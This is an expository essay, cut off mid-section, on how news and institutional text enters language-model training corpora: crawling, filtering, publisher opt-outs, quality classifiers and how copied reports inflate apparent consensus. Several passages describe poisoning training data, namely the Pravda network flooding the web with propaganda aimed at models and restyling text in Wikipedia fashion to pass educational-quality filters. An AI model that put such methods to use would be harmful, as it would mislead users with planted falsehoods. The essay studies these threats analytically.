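# The reliability of news and institutional sources as training data for language models, and self-reinforcing consensus in text corpora

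## What training corpora contain and how models learn facts from them

A language model is a computer program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. It learns to do this from a corpus, the body of text its developer trains it on. Most of this learning happens in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which now often uses trillions of words. Much of what a chatbot later states as fact about elections, medicines or court cases comes from sentences in that corpus.

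Some of those sentences come from institutional sources, meaning news organisations, journals, encyclopedias, governments and standards bodies that have a formal procedure for checking what they publish. Most of the web has no such procedure. But institutional sources also repeat one another's claims. When a newspaper reprints a news agency's mistake, an encyclopedia cites the newspaper, and a later report cites the encyclopedia, that single mistake looks like a consensus. Many of the copies stay unchanged after the first publisher corrects it.

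People disagree about how to address this problem. Some would favour established sources when choosing training text, some would give less weight to agreement that comes from copying, and some expect training to sort true claims from false ones. Each position makes assumptions about what corpora contain and how models learn from them.

### From a news page to a training example

Suppose a news agency reports that a factory fire killed twelve people, and forty newspapers put the report on their websites. The next day the agency corrects the figure to two. A few of the newspapers change their pages, and the rest leave the original figure up.

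The report's route into a corpus starts with a crawler, a program that visits and saves web pages. The most important crawler for public corpora is CCBot, which gathers pages for Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. CCBot first reads a file on the newspaper's site called robots.txt, which lists which crawlers may visit which pages. If the file allows it, CCBot saves the whole page, including menus and adverts, and other software later extracts the main text. The saved copy contains whichever death toll the page showed when CCBot visited.

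Developers then filter the text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes the filters used to make C4, a widely used public corpus, from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. These crude rules remove lines that do not end in a punctuation mark, documents with fewer than five sentences, and any document containing a word from a list of obscenities. They cut 1.1 billion English documents to 365 million and removed almost nine-tenths of the tokens (the words and pieces of words in which developers count text). None of the rules tests accuracy, so an edited fire report passes easily, whichever figure it gives.

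Deduplication, the removal of identical or nearly identical texts, should then catch copies that newspapers ran in the agency's exact wording, but will probably miss the versions they rewrote. In the last step, mixing, the developer gives each source a sampling weight, which sets the share of training text drawn from it. In *Data, Data Everywhere*, the NVIDIA researchers Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) worked with 889 billion tokens of English web crawl and a separate 94 billion tokens of news, so they could give news more or less weight than its natural share.

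They also measured the effect of the cleaning steps by training a fairly small model on the text at each stage and averaging its scores on standard tests of common sense, reading and school science. The average was 57.18 on raw text, 58.93 after deduplication and 59.50 after filtering. These gains are real and the tests are a sensible measure, but none of the steps checks whether facts in the text, such as the number of people killed in a fire, are correct.

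### What next-word prediction rewards

What survives becomes a very long series of prediction exercises. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower a quantity called the loss:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token that came next in the document, and $p$ is the probability the model gave it. The loss falls as this probability rises. The formula compares the prediction only with the document, so it does not measure whether the document is true.

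Suppose ten surviving documents contain the words "the fire killed", followed by "twelve" in nine of them and "two" in one, and nothing earlier in the documents helps predict which word comes next. A model gets the lowest average loss, about 0.33, by giving "twelve" a probability of 0.9 and "two" a probability of 0.1. If the true figure is two, a model that gave "two" a probability of 0.99 and "twelve" 0.01 would be correct but have a much higher loss, about 4.1. Both losses would be the same if the true figure were twelve.

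A language model predicts from all the text that came before, so a byline, a house style or the word "corrected" can change what it predicts next. Facts are also related to one another. A model that has learned about an inquest and two funerals may be more likely to predict "two" when a report gives the number of deaths. Truth can therefore help prediction indirectly, but experiments are needed to determine how much.

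### What audits of public corpora found

Dodge and colleagues were surprised to find that the largest single site in C4 was patents.google.com. The top 25 also included Wikipedia, newspapers and broadcasters such as The New York Times, the Los Angeles Times and Al Jazeera, and the open-access publishers PLOS and Frontiers. US government sites supplied a significant portion too. More than a tenth of the patents came from patent offices that require a language other than English, though some of these offices also accept an English version, so the share that was translated may be smaller. Google translates foreign filings by machine, sometimes after scanning a paper original with software that misreads words. The corpus can therefore contain official documents with errors that were not in the originals.

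C4 also draws heavily on the United States, where servers hosted 51.3% of the pages in a sample. Indian servers hosted only 3.4% as many pages as American ones, although India has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations. Server location is a rough proxy for who wrote a page, but that probably doesn't explain such a wide gap.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) is a broader audit of three public corpora (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma). Annotators labelled the largest web domains in each corpus and a random sample of domains. The percentages below come from this audit, and the columns do not add up to 100 because some sites fall under more than one type.

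| Type of site | Largest 2,000 domains | Random domains | Tokens in C4 | Tokens in RefinedWeb | Tokens in Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and periodicals | 50.0 | 5.3 | 11.5 | 16.8 | 22.9 |
| Encyclopedias and databases | 11.1 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Academic | 9.8 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Government | 2.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Social media and forums | 11.8 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 14.9 |
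| Organisation and personal sites | 12.7 | 71.2 | 48.5 | 57.3 | 46.3 |
| Blogs | 3.9 | 15.1 | 23.2 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Online shops | 10.1 | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.6 | 17.7 |

News, forums and encyclopedias account for 72.9% of the largest domains, while personal and company sites, blogs and shops make up 97% of the random sample. The claims that most of the corpus is news and that most of it is company websites can therefore both sound well founded, depending on whether someone counts big domains or tokens. The token columns matter most for training, but they are estimates with wide margins. The news share of Dolma, for example, is 22.9%, give or take 10.9 percentage points. Parmar and colleagues counted documents instead, running a trained classifier over more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots up to August 2023. Homepages, news articles and blogs made up over 65% of the total, and finance, law and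 science were among the scarcest subjects.

"News" is also a loose label. Common Crawl publishes a separate news collection, and El Ouadi and Beskow (2026) examined its contents for the first half of 2023 in *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT*. The largest contributor was the companies subdomain of the French newspaper Le Figaro, with more than a million pages, but Nike's shop also contributed over 92,000 and Reddit close to 20,000. They also found that only 5.4% of the combined domains in this collection and GDELT, another world news database of about the same size, appeared in both. Two developers could therefore both train models on world news and use largely different publications.

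All these audits cover public datasets, but the corpora used to train current frontier models are not public. Parmar and colleagues noted in 2024 that most leading developers did not disclose how they turned raw sources into a final training set. The older audits are the best record available, but nobody outside the companies can check how closely today's corpora resemble the audited datasets.

### Who has left the crawl, and who returns under licence

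Many reputable news sites have begun disallowing AI crawlers since C4 was built. In August 2023 OpenAI announced that its training crawler, GPTBot, would obey robots.txt, which gave publishers a way to opt out. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) reports that among news sites rated reputable by the organisation Media Bias/Fact Check, the share disallowing at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Among sites with the organisation's worst ratings, the share in 2025 was 9.1%.

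Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, also found that outlets with higher ratings for factual reporting were more likely to block GPTBot. Among 3,668 rated outlets, 55.4% of those with high ratings blocked it, compared with 8.4% of those with mixed ratings and 3.7% of those with low ratings. Politically neutral outlets blocked it more often (58.0%) than left-leaning (19.6%) or right-leaning (4.1%) outlets.

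There is only limited evidence that low-quality text is taking up more of training corpora. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in FineWeb, a public, cleaned English version of Common Crawl, text from highly rated outlets fell from an already small 0.46% of tokens in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 release. They also report growth in text from strongly partisan sites, but the figures differ between their results and discussion sections, and they do not claim that blocking caused the changes. The share of FineWeb text they scored as good for educational quality rose slightly, from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

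Blocking Common Crawl also does not remove text it has already collected. More than 20% of the pre-2024 text still in FineWeb's educational subset comes from domains that now block it. Developers lose newer reporting, and Longpre and colleagues warned in 2024 that restrictions would shift corpora towards older material. A blocked article may still enter a corpus through another site. News Break, an aggregator that carries other publishers' stories, supplied 860,118 pages to Common Crawl's news collection in those six months of 2023.

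*Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training bots* (Tobitt, January 2026) reported that 79% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites blocked at least one training crawler. The BBC, The New York Times and the Associated Press blocked every AI crawler in the analysis, while Fox News, The Independent and Politico blocked none. *Proibido treinar, permitido citar. A estratégia de 70 publishers face à IA*, published by the Portuguese outlet ECO in November 2026, reported on an analysis of 70 large publishers by the consultancy FT Strategies. These publishers seem to object much more to training than to being cited. CCBot was the most widely blocked crawler, at 68.6%, while only 22.9% of the publishers blocked the crawler that gets them cited in ChatGPT's search answers.

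Blocking is much rarer outside the big titles. Of 263 South African news sites, 30.4% named an AI crawler to keep out, and smaller and community outlets mostly did not, according to allAfrica's *South Africa: 'Extraction Without Compensation'*. Rates are lower still on the web at large. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million sites in five European countries and found opt-outs on 0.70% of German sites and 3.82% of Czech sites. Most of the Czech opt-outs were defaults that a web-shop platform or hosting company had set for its customers. So the political gradient among news outlets may partly reflect which outlets have technical staff. Lawenda reads Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues as showing that popularity alone does not explain the gap in blocking between reputable and misinformation sites. However, a site's popularity is a poor measure of its technical staffing.

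Blocking crawlers in robots.txt also doesn't prove that a site's text is absent from training data, since compliance is voluntary. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt. But TollBit, a company that tracks bots for publishers, found that 30% of AI bot scrapes in the last quarter of 2025 went against the site's instructions, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. The two findings may be compatible, because TollBit's worst offender was an OpenAI agent that fetches pages to answer users' questions and is separate from OpenAI's GPTBot crawler.

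Blocked text can also return to training corpora through licensing deals. Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, has blocked all bots without explicit permission since May 2026, according to Deck (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*. It permits three of OpenAI's bots, and OpenAI has a licensing deal worth more than $250 million with its parent company, News Corp. Meta pays News Corp up to $50 million a year and may train on its article archives, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp*.

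It is often hard to tell whether a deal covers training. Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* reports that the 2025 agreements typically did, including for paywalled articles. The Washington Post's announced deal with OpenAI, however, does not mention training. The New York Times lets Amazon train on its work, according to Press Gazette's *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*. CNN signed with Google in October 2026 without saying whether the deal covers training, according to TheWrap's *CNN Strikes Multiyear AI Content Deal With Google*. For news businesses, the money is now mainly in retrieval, where a system fetches documents when a user asks a question and adds them to the model's prompt. Digiday's *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* makes this point about one of the latest contracts.

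Most licensed publishers are large. An interviewee in the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies, publishers have been picking one of two options* said that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. If so, licensing restores professionally edited text, but in some countries that text contains only one newsroom's version of events.

### Reliability, independence and correction

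Nearly all the figures on blocking depend on someone's judgment of which outlets are reliable. Media Bias/Fact Check rates each outlet by hand. It grades factual reporting from very low to very high, gives an overall credibility rating, and assigns a category such as "Least Biased", "Left-Center" or "Conspiracy-Pseudoscience". It marks outlets down for poor sourcing and for not being open about who edits the site. The company NewsGuard sells similar ratings. Lin and colleagues compared sets of such ratings in 2023 and found that they largely agree.

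That agreement is some evidence that the ratings are reliable, but raters who share an idea of what good journalism looks like (named editors, a corrections page, attribution to officials) will agree even where that idea is wrong. An outlet that faithfully repeats a mistaken police statement would score well with all of them. The ratings are probably still good at finding sites that invent stories, since those sites fail on almost any criteria.

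 Even a perfect rating would describe an outlet's habits, and a corpus is made of individual texts.

Judging the fire report therefore requires knowing how independent its sources are, as well as how reliable they are. Source reliability is how often what a source states is true, and source independence is the degree to which two sources reached a claim separately, so that they do not share errors. Suppose each newspaper gets a death toll wrong 5% of the time. If three of them sent their own reporters and erred independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.05 cubed, or one in 8,000. If all three copied the agency, that chance is the agency's own error rate, and the second and third newspapers add no evidence. The newspapers' reliability ratings are the same in both cases. A neighbour who counted two stretchers is an independent witness even if the neighbour's blog is badly rated,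 but the forty newspapers do not amount to forty independent witnesses.

Corpora can also miss corrections, meaning any official notice that a published text was wrong. Even when the agency is excellent and a rival has separately confirmed its first figure from the same confused scene, the corpus can contain a text that both have since withdrawn. Ordinary pipeline choices can make this more likely. When Parmar and colleagues chose which of several near-identical documents to keep, favouring older sources gave better test scores than favouring newer ones (60.47 against 58.93). Applied to the fire report, that rule would tend to keep "twelve". A snapshot also stays as it was on the day of the crawl. C4 dates from April 2019, so it contains no corrections that newspapers have made since then.

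## The case for favouring established sources

One response to these problems is to train models on more text from publishers that make fewer mistakes. At a news agency, an editor will usually ask the reporter where the death toll from a factory fire came from before the story goes out. If the story wrongly blames the factory's owner, the owner can sue. Academic journals send papers to outside specialists, who can ask for changes or advise against publication. Most of the shops, blogs and personal sites in a web corpus have no such checks, so their factual claims are probably right less often.

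The correction also counts in the agency's favour, because it shows that somebody kept checking the death toll after the first report and that the agency would admit a mistake in public. A site that has never corrected anything has probably not been looking for errors.

These checks don't catch every error. Libel law protects reputations, so it gives a newspaper little reason to check a date or a drug dose, and peer reviewers rarely repeat the experiments they review. But the case for favouring established sources requires only that checked text contain fewer errors on average than unchecked text, which is hard to dispute.

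Supporters of favouring established sources can also argue that developers have no practical alternative. Nobody can fact-check billions of pages, but a page's address usually shows who published it. Researchers have tried other signals, but these also tend to rely on human ratings of publishers. *Mapping the Media Landscape* (2024) uses links among 17,000 news sources. It assigns a starting value of 1 to outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates high for factual reporting and −1 to those rated low. It then estimates a value for each unrated outlet from its place in the network. *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (2025) uses the wording of 1.4 million articles from Common Crawl's news collection. It labels each article according to a consensus of expert ratings of its website, so an accurate article on a low-rated site counts as low quality. Both methods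 can extend ratings to far more text than people could read, but they also carry over the raters' mistakes.

### How a quality filter scores a page

Few developers rate publishers one by one. Many use a quality filter, a rule or trained classifier that decides which web pages enter a corpus. A simple classifier works like this:

1. The developer collects a set of pages that count as good, such as encyclopedia articles, and a comparison set of ordinary web pages.
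2. Software turns each page into numbers, for example by counting how often each word appears.
3. Training gives every word a weight. Words that are commoner in the good set get positive weights, and words that are commoner in the comparison set get negative ones.
4. The classifier scores all the remaining pages, and the developer keeps those with high scores.

The score is

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_i w_i c_i)}}$$

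where $c_i$ is the number of times word $i$ appears on the page, $w_i$ is the weight of that word, and $b$ is a constant. A score near 1 means that the page resembles the good set. Changing "twelve" to "two" in the fire report alters two of the counts slightly and hardly moves the score, so a filter like this is no better than C4's rules at catching the wrong death toll.

OpenAI used a filter of this kind for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The good set was Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the comparison set was unfiltered Common Crawl. So the filter favoured a mixture of institutional publishing and popularity on Reddit.

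Some developers have used news as an example of good data. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes an Arabic corpus whose good examples include SANAD, a collection of Arabic news articles. The stated reason is that the good datasets are curated and more consistent in their language. These criteria are a sensible way to find clean Arabic prose, but meeting them is not evidence that the articles are accurate.

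Many newer filters select for educational value instead. To make FineWeb-Edu, a widely used subset of FineWeb, researchers at Hugging Face had a large language model, Llama 3, rate the educational value of about half a million pieces of text from 0 to 5. They then trained a much smaller model to predict those scores, because running the large model over the whole web would cost too much. They kept only pages that scored at least 3. The small model can process only 512 tokens at a time, so a correction at the bottom of a long article would probably not affect its score.

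The filter for another public corpus, DCLM, selects pages that resemble a reference set consisting mostly of conversations with GPT-4, a later OpenAI model. Developers who use this filter therefore favour text that resembles a chatbot's answers rather than text from publishers with editors.

### Why newer mixtures contain more papers and less news

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, examined what such filters keep. They sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl into 24 topics, such as health and politics, and 24 formats, such as news articles and academic writing. They then searched for the mix of topics and formats that would give the best results on two common tests, MMLU and HellaSwag. MMLU consists of exam questions on academic and professional subjects. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday description.

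To choose the mixtures, the researchers trained 512 very small models on different random mixtures of topics, and another 512 on different random mixtures of formats. They fitted a statistical model that predicts test performance from the mixture, and used it to search for better ones. They capped each category at 6.5 times its natural share to avoid running out of documents. Finally, they trained larger models, with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on the chosen mixtures.

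The table gives the percentage of the corpus in some of the formats before selection, in the mixture for both tests, and after each of the two quality filters.

| Format | Before selection | Mixture for both tests | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News article | 9.0 | 3.1 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 16.9 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Knowledge article | 3.6 | 6.2 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
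| Tutorial | 3.6 | 20.3 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Personal blog | 22.9 | 19.7 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Product page | 11.5 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 2.8 |

Academic writing grew to about six times its original share, close to the limit, while news fell to about a third of its share. Both filters also raised the share of academic writing and lowered that of news. Current practice therefore supports only part of the case for established sources, because it brings in more papers and encyclopedia-style articles but cuts newspapers, which also have editors and libel lawyers.

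This doesn't show that news is bad training text, because neither test has questions about how many people died in a fire or who won a local election. A mixture chosen for these tests therefore needn't include much news. The exact figures are also uncertain. The best share of news was 4.5% for MMLU alone and 7.0% for HellaSwag alone, but 3.1% for the two together, which is lower than either and looks at least partly like noise. Wettig and colleagues warn that their predictions rest on relatively few small training runs and may not carry over to larger models.

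Their mixture of topics and formats raised the average score on nine tests from 51.6% to 54.6%, slightly more than the FineWeb-Edu filter did on its own (54.2%). They also copied the shares of topics and formats that FineWeb-Edu produces but picked pages at random within each group, which gave 84% of the filter's improvement. So most of this filter's benefit comes from choosing kinds of page, and only a little could come from choosing the more accurate of two news reports. The same method gave only 35% of the DCLM filter's improvement, so that filter must do more to separate pages of the same kind, though nobody has shown that it separates them by accuracy.

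### Whether the scores follow accuracy

Suchin Gururangan and colleagues tested this in 2022 by running a GPT-3-style quality filter on a new dataset of US high school newspaper articles and comparing its scores with facts about the schools. The filter was more likely to rate articles as high quality if they came from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. The researchers also found that the filter's scores did not correspond to the factuality of news outlets or to literary acclaim.

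The most serious objection to how developers have favoured established sources in practice is that a filter can be very good at removing spam and still be useless for choosing between a careful newspaper and a careless one. It can also remove accurate accounts from places with few professional writers, where a student newspaper may be the only publication that sent a reporter to a local fire.

Supporters of established sources can fairly reply that the experiment tested a filter that scores wording, so it is not evidence against using ratings of publishers instead. But most large public corpora rely on filters that score text, so the objection applies to much of what developers do now.

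No one seems to have published a repeat of the factuality test on the newer educational filters. The closest work concerns style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia. They instructed it to keep the information and change only the presentation. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar classifiers from NVIDIA.

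All three gave the rewritten versions higher scores. The FineWeb-Edu average rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two averages rose from just under 1.2 to about 1.6. With a pass mark of 3, between 5% and 7% of the rewritten documents passed even though their originals had scored 2 or less. That share is small, but anyone who wants to get propaganda into a corpus can choose to write in this style.

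Part of the problem seems to come from the large model whose scores the small ones imitate. Human annotators who rated 100 documents using the same instructions scored them 0.77 points lower on average than the large model did. The gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary sample, because the researchers picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting. Rewriting can also make a page easier to learn from, which would justify a somewhat higher educational score. But it cannot make a false claim true, so Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz give good reason to doubt that these filters select for accuracy any better than GPT-3's did.

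### Training without the publishers that opted out

If established sources are valuable training data, models should get worse without them. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* by filtering FineWeb-Edu to remove every document from sites whose robots.txt files disallowed AI crawlers in January 2025. This cut the corpus by 8%, and many of the sites that lost the most documents were news, science or medical sites. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each of the original and filtered versions.

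The average score on ten general tests was 42.5 with the blocked sites and 42.8 without them. The researchers then also removed all 1,158 news publishers on a public list, about another 4% of the tokens, and the average was 42.6. These differences are too small to mean anything. Removing news did not hurt performance even on questions about political claims and facts that change over time, where the researchers expected it to help.

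One reason is that other sites reprint the news, so a lot of the reporting stayed in the corpus after the experiment removed many of the publishers. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents contained a run of 50 tokens that also appears on The New York Times's site, compared with 0.267% after the removals. The researchers found that many of the remaining matches were republished articles.

Excluding the blocked sites reduced specialist knowledge more. Fan and colleagues took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without those sites and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without blocked text on a particular subject. Adding the medical sites raised the score from 61.4 to 63.0 on questions from biomedical research papers, and from 44.5 to 46.9 on a set of public health and science claims. Adding the news sites slightly lowered the score on questions from Reuters articles, from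 65.1 to 64.6. These results fit the idea that medical research has fewer substitutes than news does. But the gains are modest, and in a model with much less training, the medical text did not help with the research questions.

In the first pair of models, which were trained from scratch, the model without the blocked sites also did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on claims deliberately altered to mislead a model. The result on altered claims is the most useful one for supporters of established sources, because it concerns telling true statements from false ones. The researchers think newspaper articles may help models resist such claims, but this explanation is a guess.

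The researchers also wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about details in New York Times articles. The model trained on everything got 28.9% right, compared with 27.5% for the model trained without the blocked sites. That difference of 14 questions could easily be chance. Small models know so little about individual news events that a loss would be hard to detect with this test, and a much larger model might lose more. The results show that a developer can leave out major publishers without much effect on the usual test scores, but they are weaker evidence about how often the model would make false statements about the news.

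### Flooding and the Pravda network

Some publishers put false text online in the hope that models will absorb it, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of over 190 websites, now usually called the Pravda network, that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the training of a multilingual model, cites investigations that counted more than 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024 alone. The investigators concluded that the network's main aim seemed to be getting into training data, since it made little effort to attract human readers.

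Flooding gives developers a strong reason to consider who published a page. If every page counts equally, anyone who can publish a million pages can outweigh all the reporters who went to the scene of an event. A developer can prevent this by giving most weight to publishers with a long record of accurate work, so that a thousand new websites have very little influence on the model.

*AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes a test of this threat by NewsGuard, the ratings company where Sadeghi is an editor. In March 2025 its analysts questioned ten leading chatbots about false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims as fact about a third of the time and often cited Pravda articles. Several chatbots had also repeated a Russian story that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a missile strike in Ukraine. The Danish military told NewsGuard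 that it had no such instructor. NewsGuard sells a product that helps AI companies block such claims, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

The developers of TildeOpen removed the network from their training data, along with other sites on lists of disinformation sources or under EU sanctions. Sadeghi doubts that blocking sites is enough, because the network keeps adding new ones and mostly republishes claims from elsewhere. By May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but were still repeating Russian claims, citing other propaganda sites instead. If she is right, starting from a list of trusted publishers should work better than trying to keep a list of bad ones up to date.

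This argument assumes that the chatbots learned the false claims in training. A chatbot with web search may instead have retrieved a Pravda article while answering, and changing the training corpus would not fix that.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, argued for something close to this second explanation. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeating each from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited Pravda warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation, but about a third treated the claim as one side of a disagreement.

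Three of the prompts concerned well-known falsehoods that major news outlets had already debunked, and none of the answers to these cited Pravda. All 34 citations came from the other ten prompts, which used NewsGuard's questions or very specific claims from Pravda stories. The researchers concluded that chatbots cite Pravda when their searches find little else, a gap in reliable coverage known as a data void. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

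The study by Alyukov and colleagues weakens NewsGuard's headline figure, but it can't rule out an effect of training. According to an appendix, every chatbot could decide when to search the web, so the answers mix what the model had learned with what it had just found. The 416 answers also come from only 13 prompts, and most of the chatbots gave nearly the same answer each time. More importantly, the study found the problem mainly on obscure subjects, which both explanations predict, because propaganda in a corpus should also have its greatest effect where the model has seen little else.

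Sadeghi agrees that data voids matter. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine, which reporters from many countries covered, every chatbot except the Chinese model DeepSeek correctly described it as a Russian atrocity. The two sides mostly disagree about how common the failures are and whether anyone has successfully manipulated the models.

Studies of chatbot citations can't establish whether models were trained on Pravda articles. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of Common Crawl, provides more direct evidence. It reports that the archive contains Pravda articles and that there are signs that models have learned from them. The researchers call this early evidence, and a page's presence in Common Crawl doesn't mean that it survived a particular developer's filters.

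The best evidence for an effect through training concerns state-controlled media more generally. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined six studies and concluded that government control of the press already affects model output through training data. They found state-coordinated media in open corpora, ran pretraining experiments, and then audited commercial models and compared countries. The pretraining experiments are especially useful here because the researchers control the training text, so web search cannot explain the result. Solomon Messing, one of the paper's authors, later tested whether newer models had memorised phrases from state media. When given the first half of a phrase, the newer models supplied the second half much more often than the models in the original study.

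These findings support the claim that it matters whose text a model trains on, but they complicate the case for simply favouring established institutions. State newspapers and broadcasters are often among the largest and oldest publishers in their countries, with professional editors and a formal house style. A filter that selects for polished prose would probably keep most of their articles. Excluding them requires judging whether their editors are free to contradict the government.

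## The case that agreement among institutions can be one source repeated

Few people would count newspapers controlled by one government as separate sources, but a free press has a milder form of the same problem. Most local papers can't send a reporter to every fire, so they subscribe to a news agency. A company's press release reaches hundreds of newsrooms at once, and a paper that misses a rival's story will often publish its own version and credit the rival. Justin Lewis and other researchers at Cardiff University examined more than 2,000 British newspaper stories and reported in 2008 that about 60% consisted wholly or mainly of agency copy or publicity material. Many newsrooms have lost staff since then, so the share has probably not fallen much.

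People can discount agreement among newspapers that share a source and still accept that established newspapers are reliable. When a newspaper runs a news agency's report of a fire, a careful editor can check the spelling of every name and still know nothing about the fire beyond what the agency wrote. Forty articles in forty good newspapers may therefore contain only the evidence of one phone call to the fire brigade, but pretraining on them exposes a model to the claim forty times, and it learns to predict the claim with more confidence. Deduplication can miss rewritten versions, which then look like separate reports.

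### What forty copies are worth

Suppose that $n$ newspapers each estimate the cost of the fire damage. Each estimate has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two newspapers have correlation $r$. If $r$ is 0, the newspapers go wrong separately, and if $r$ is 1, they all make the same error. The error of their average then has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

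because each of the $n$ errors contributes $\sigma^2$ and each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs contributes $r\sigma^2$. An average of $m$ fully independent estimates would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two variances equal and solving for $m$ gives the number of independent sources that the newspapers are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Forty newspapers with $r = 0.5$ count as 40/20.5, or about 2. Adding more newspapers hardly helps because the result can't exceed $1/r$. A thousand would still count as slightly less than 2. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 reduces forty newspapers to about 8.

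Here $r$ describes errors, not answers. Forty reporters who each worked out the right figure will also print the same number, and their agreement deserves full weight. Someone who sees only the matching figures can't tell this case from copying, so the value of 0.5 is an illustration. The right value for news reports in a training corpus is unknown.

The same point applies to claims that are either true or false. Suppose someone alleges that the factory's owner had locked the fire exits, and the odds that this is true are 1 to 10 before any report appears. Suppose an independent report of locked exits is four times as likely if the allegation is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each independent report then multiplies the odds by four. Once the original report exists, a copy of it is equally likely whether the allegation is true or false, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

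| Evidence | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 0.1 × 4 | 0.4 to 1 | 29% |
| Forty copies of one report | 0.1 × 4 | 0.4 to 1 | 29% |
| Three independent reports | 0.1 × 4³ | 6.4 to 1 | 86% |
| Forty copies, mistaken for independent reports | 0.1 × 4⁴⁰ | about 10²³ to 1 | almost 100% |

Real newspapers do some checking, so they fall between copying and independence. Suppose thirty-nine papers receive the agency's story, and each editor separately decides whether to run it. An editor prints it 90% of the time if it is true and 80% of the time if it is false, because editors occasionally notice errors. If thirty-five papers print the story and four leave it out, their decisions multiply the odds that it is true by about 3.9, which is roughly what one more independent report would add. But a corpus contains only the stories that papers printed, and anyone who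 counted the thirty-five and overlooked the four would multiply the odds by about 62.

### How a crowd settles on the wrong answer

Editors can also copy one another's judgment without copying any text. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how this happens and called the result an informational cascade.

Imagine editors who decide one after another whether to publish an allegation that is as likely to be true as false. Each has a private tip that is right 70% of the time, and each can see earlier editors' decisions but not their tips.

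1. The first editor follows her own tip.
2. The second also follows his tip if it agrees with her decision. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and he tosses a coin.
3. If the first two made the same decision, the third editor does best to copy them, even when her own tip points the other way.
4. The fourth editor learns nothing from the third, who would have made that decision anyway, and is in the same position. So is everyone after that.

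After two decisions, the editors have a 59.5% chance of having settled on the right answer and a 19.5% chance of having settled on the wrong one. In the remaining 21% of cases, the first two disagreed and the process starts again. In the long run about a quarter of cascades are wrong, even though each editor makes the best use of what he or she can see. If forty editors had each voted on their own tips, the majority would have been wrong less than 1% of the time.

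In the model, editors see earlier decisions but not the reasons for them. If a newspaper prints its evidence, other editors can judge that evidence themselves, which makes a wrong cascade less likely. Cascades should also be fragile, because the later editors' agreement rests on very little information and one well-publicised new fact can reverse it.

### A belief about a muscle disease

Scientific papers present their evidence and cite their sources, so unsupported beliefs ought to have trouble surviving in them. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, examined a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. The belief was that patients' muscles produce β-amyloid, a protein that also builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the muscles. Greenberg, a neurologist, found 242 English-language papers that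 discussed the claim and traced the 675 relevant citations between them.

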